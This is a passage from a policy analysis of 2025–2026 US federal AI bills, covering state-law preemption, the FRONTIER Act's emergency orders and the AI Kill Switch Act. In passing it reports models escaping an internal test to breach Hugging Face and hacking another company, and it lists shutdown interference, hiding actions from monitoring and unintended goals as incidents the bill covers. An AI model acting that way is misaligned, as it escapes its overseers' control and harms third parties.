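Congress could settle many of these conflicts by passing a law that gives an agency a defined power to stop a dangerous model and lists the state laws it overrides. Members of both parties wrote similar bills in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

### The failed attempts of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, without putting federal safety rules in their place. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill.

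Republican lawmakers circulated similar language that November, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to add it to the annual defense bill but dropped it in December. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. President Trump then signed the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws.

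### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, eight days before the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The draft would override state laws and impose federal duties modeled on them.

Under the draft, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, within 15 days. They would also hire a private verifier, licensed by CAISI, to check whether they followed the framework and whether it was good enough. The Illinois audit does not cover the second question. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Jay Obernolte's office lists fines of up to $1 million a day and court enforcement sought by federal and state attorneys general. It lists no power for an official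 to stop a release because a model is dangerous.

The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says the draft would "federalize" some state laws, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and preempt others, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Roll Call notes that the draft makes no such distinction. Both groups of laws would stop applying, but only the "federalized" ones would have a federal counterpart.

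Trahan's office said the draft would preserve state rules on activities that occur "upon or after the deployment" of a model. SB 53 requires a transparency report at deployment, and many reportable incidents would happen later, so California could have argued that the draft preserved those reporting duties.

LawAI, the legal institute where Charlie Bullock works, called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, and thought the order against Fable 5 had shown the need for such a framework. But it advised Congress not to pass the draft as written. It wanted narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers.

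### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The sponsors' next version, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), went further on federal power. The bill, which they introduced in the House on July 23, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could cover everyone or only certain users, such as people in a particular country. Violating an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

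The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step by explaining in writing why the danger was too urgent. If Secretary Lutnick had used this power against Anthropic on June 12, the longest possible timetable would have been:

- **June 12:** The provisional order takes effect.
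- **June 22:** Anthropic's last day to request a hearing.
- **July 22:** The Secretary's last day to decide, if Anthropic applied on June 22.
- **July 27:** The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it.
- **October 25:** A final order issued on July 27 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it.

A final order would last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but would have to make a new finding based on the facts at each renewal.

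At the hearing, the department would have to give the developer all the information it had relied on and show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Anthropic had no such right in June, when it complained that it had received no details. But the Secretary would choose the hearing officer.

Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to set out the facts and reasons in writing. The Secretary would also have to apply any methods the department had published for assessing the danger, though the bill does not require it to publish any for this purpose. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but would appoint that official and could disregard the advice.

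### When a court could step in

A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which could set the order aside as arbitrary or contrary to law. This review would be much broader than export control law allows. But no court could review a provisional order until a final order had followed, with one exception for constitutional claims.

Lutnick lifted the June controls after 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an 18-day provisional order would have ended before a judge could review whether the evidence supported it, and if no final order followed, no judge could ever do so. However, the bill bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on materially the same facts.

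The delay would also raise a First Amendment problem if the order stopped a developer from publishing model weights and a court treated the weights as expression, because *Freedman v. Maryland* requires prompt judicial review of such a restraint. The bill's exception covers claims that the emergency power itself, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional, but it does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order suppresses speech.

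### How high is the standard?

The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which is looser than the ordinary sense of a disaster about to happen. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a disaster on roughly the scale that SB 53 covers. Read literally, the standard could apply to any model that poses such a risk today, even if nobody expects an attack soon. A court might give more weight to the ordinary meaning of "imminent", but judges usually follow a statute's own definitions.

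It is unclear whether Fable 5 would have met this standard. For cyber weapons, the definition covers only assistance "that is not publicly available", and Anthropic showed that weaker public models could find the same flaws. A separate exclusion for public information helps Anthropic less, because it does not cover information available only from another AI model.

The evidence might come from licensed verifiers, which would be a better source than an investor's phone call. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier to assess them at least every six months. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

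### Would it have prevented the June order?

The bill would make emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action taken for that reason. The clause covers actions with the "purpose or effect" of restricting deployment, so OpenAI could arguably have used it to challenge the request to hold back GPT-5.6.

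However, whether the clause applies depends on the government's reason for acting. In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that the clause did not apply. A developer would then have to prove that fear of a catastrophe was a substantial part of the real reason. Congress could close this gap by extending the clause to every national security restriction on a model's release.

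### What would happen to state law?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it has no end date. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the bill would displace existing laws like SB 53, but it also bars states from enforcing such obligations, which suggests that it would.

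The bill would therefore probably override the main duties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Their whistleblower rules might survive, because protecting employees from retaliation is outside the three areas. The bill has no whistleblower section, although the June draft had one.

Preemption would be permanent but would cover fewer subjects than in June. A state could not require developers to get approval before a release, because the section on audits covers such requirements. But a law like SB 1047, which did not require approval but would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, does not clearly fall within any of the three areas, so California could argue that it could still pass one.

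State attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. They could receive incident reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day, but a suit by the US Attorney General over the same violations would pause theirs.

In some respects the federal duties would be stricter than the state ones. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours, whereas California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI would probably have had to report its breach of Hugging Face under the federal rules, though California officials considered it outside SB 53.

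The bill would also let a developer in Larkspur's position delay its public transparency report while it supplied a model confidentially for security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department first.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a separate bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), on the same day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) noted that it came days after a frontier model hacked another AI company. The bill would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems. It would apply to companies earning at least $500 million a year from systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

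The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the cybersecurity agency CISA, could order a shutdown or a lesser step after a "covered incident". The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include:

- an AI system interfering with an instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
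- a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring
- a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The response must be proportionate, but the bill sets no time limit on an order and does not require that the company receive written reasons. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Unless the court suspended the order, the company would have to obey it in the meantime or risk penalties of up to $20 million a day.

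Officials could use this power only after something had gone wrong, so they could not hold back a model because of its test results. The power also would not have covered the bypass of Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers found it and the model had not acted against its developer's wishes. The bill also excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI could have argued that this exempted the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test, although the government could have replied that the test ended when the models escaped.

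The AI Kill Switch Act would leave SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 in place. It would override state law only on public records, by exempting information that companies give Homeland Security from state disclosure laws.

The two July bills could conflict if Congress passed both as written. The FRONTIER Act would block any other law from authorizing a restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act. The AI Kill Switch Act does not, so a company could challenge a shutdown order issued to prevent a further disaster.

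### The Senate negotiations

In September, Reuters reported that Senators Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill on the most advanced models. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

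The senators had not agreed on how much power the government would have, and they disagreed mainly about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If private testers ran the tests instead, the government would have to rely on their results when deciding whether to block a release.

A duty of care would also set a general federal standard for how safe a model must be. California and New York dropped such a standard from their bills. The states' own standards would matter less under a federal duty of care, but how much state law would survive depends on wording that nobody had published by mid-September.

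| | June draft | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | No official | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | The federal government; agency not reported |
| Standard | None for blocking | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | The government judges the model unsafe |
| Evidence | Reports by licensed verifiers, used to check compliance | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | The Secretary's determination | Still in dispute |
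| How long | Not applicable | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 days | No limit | Not reported |
| Court review | When an attorney general sues | After a final order, with an exception for constitutional claims | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days | Federal court |
| State law | Overrides laws on model development for three years | Permanently overrides rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Stays in place, except for public records laws | Overrides state AI laws; scope not reported |

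### Who wants what

Safety groups mostly like the federal duties and dislike the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), called the June draft's preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a maximum. ARI also ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify overriding the states. ARI was somewhat warmer toward the July bill, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates.

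Carson's objection is strongest when Congress is slow. Illinois passed an audit law within a year of SB 53, but under a permanent federal rule, states would have to wait for Congress or the Commerce Department to respond to a new danger. The three-year limit in the June draft partly addressed this concern, but the sponsors removed it in July.

Governor Pritzker and the 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September also want federal action, but they may not want it to override state laws. The FRONTIER Act would let states help enforce federal rules but would take away their power to write their own.

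OpenAI, which objects to a patchwork of state rules, would get a single federal standard. In return, the largest developers would face closer supervision, since a licensed verifier would judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving the government the power to block a model's deployment, with safeguards against favoritism. The FRONTIER Act includes some safeguards of this kind. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, tell Congress about every order within three days and state what a developer must do to have an order lifted. If officials blocked one company's model but ignored a competitor's equally dangerous one, the first company could argue in court that the order was arbitrary.

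These protections are weaker at the start, when favoritism could do the most damage. A provisional order might make a company miss a product launch, and the Secretary would not have to publish it. An independent panel that reviewed each provisional order within a few days would be a better safeguard than a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary.

Conner, of the Center for American Progress, also supports a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He sees the two July bills as early attempts. Congress could override an order only by passing a law, which the president could veto, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by resolution alone.

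Opponents of licensing have reason to be wary of any power to block models, even if companies can launch without permission. A developer that knows the Secretary can stop a model may ask for approval first, as OpenAI waited for the administration in June. Yet the Commerce Department has already stopped a model without such a law. The FRONTIER Act would at least subject this power to deadlines and require published reasons, although it should also allow a court to review the first order.

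### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17. In the Senate, Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one.

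On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline for another bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

In early December, lawmakers were considering whether to add stricter chip export controls to the annual defense bill, one of the last major bills of the session. Those controls would neither let the federal government block models nor override state safety laws.

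The Remote Access Security Act and other pending bills will lapse if they have not passed by early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the new Congress to leave the patchwork of state laws in place for now, but thinks it could eventually bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. President Trump could veto either. He told foreign leaders in November that his administration opposes "any form of robust regulation".
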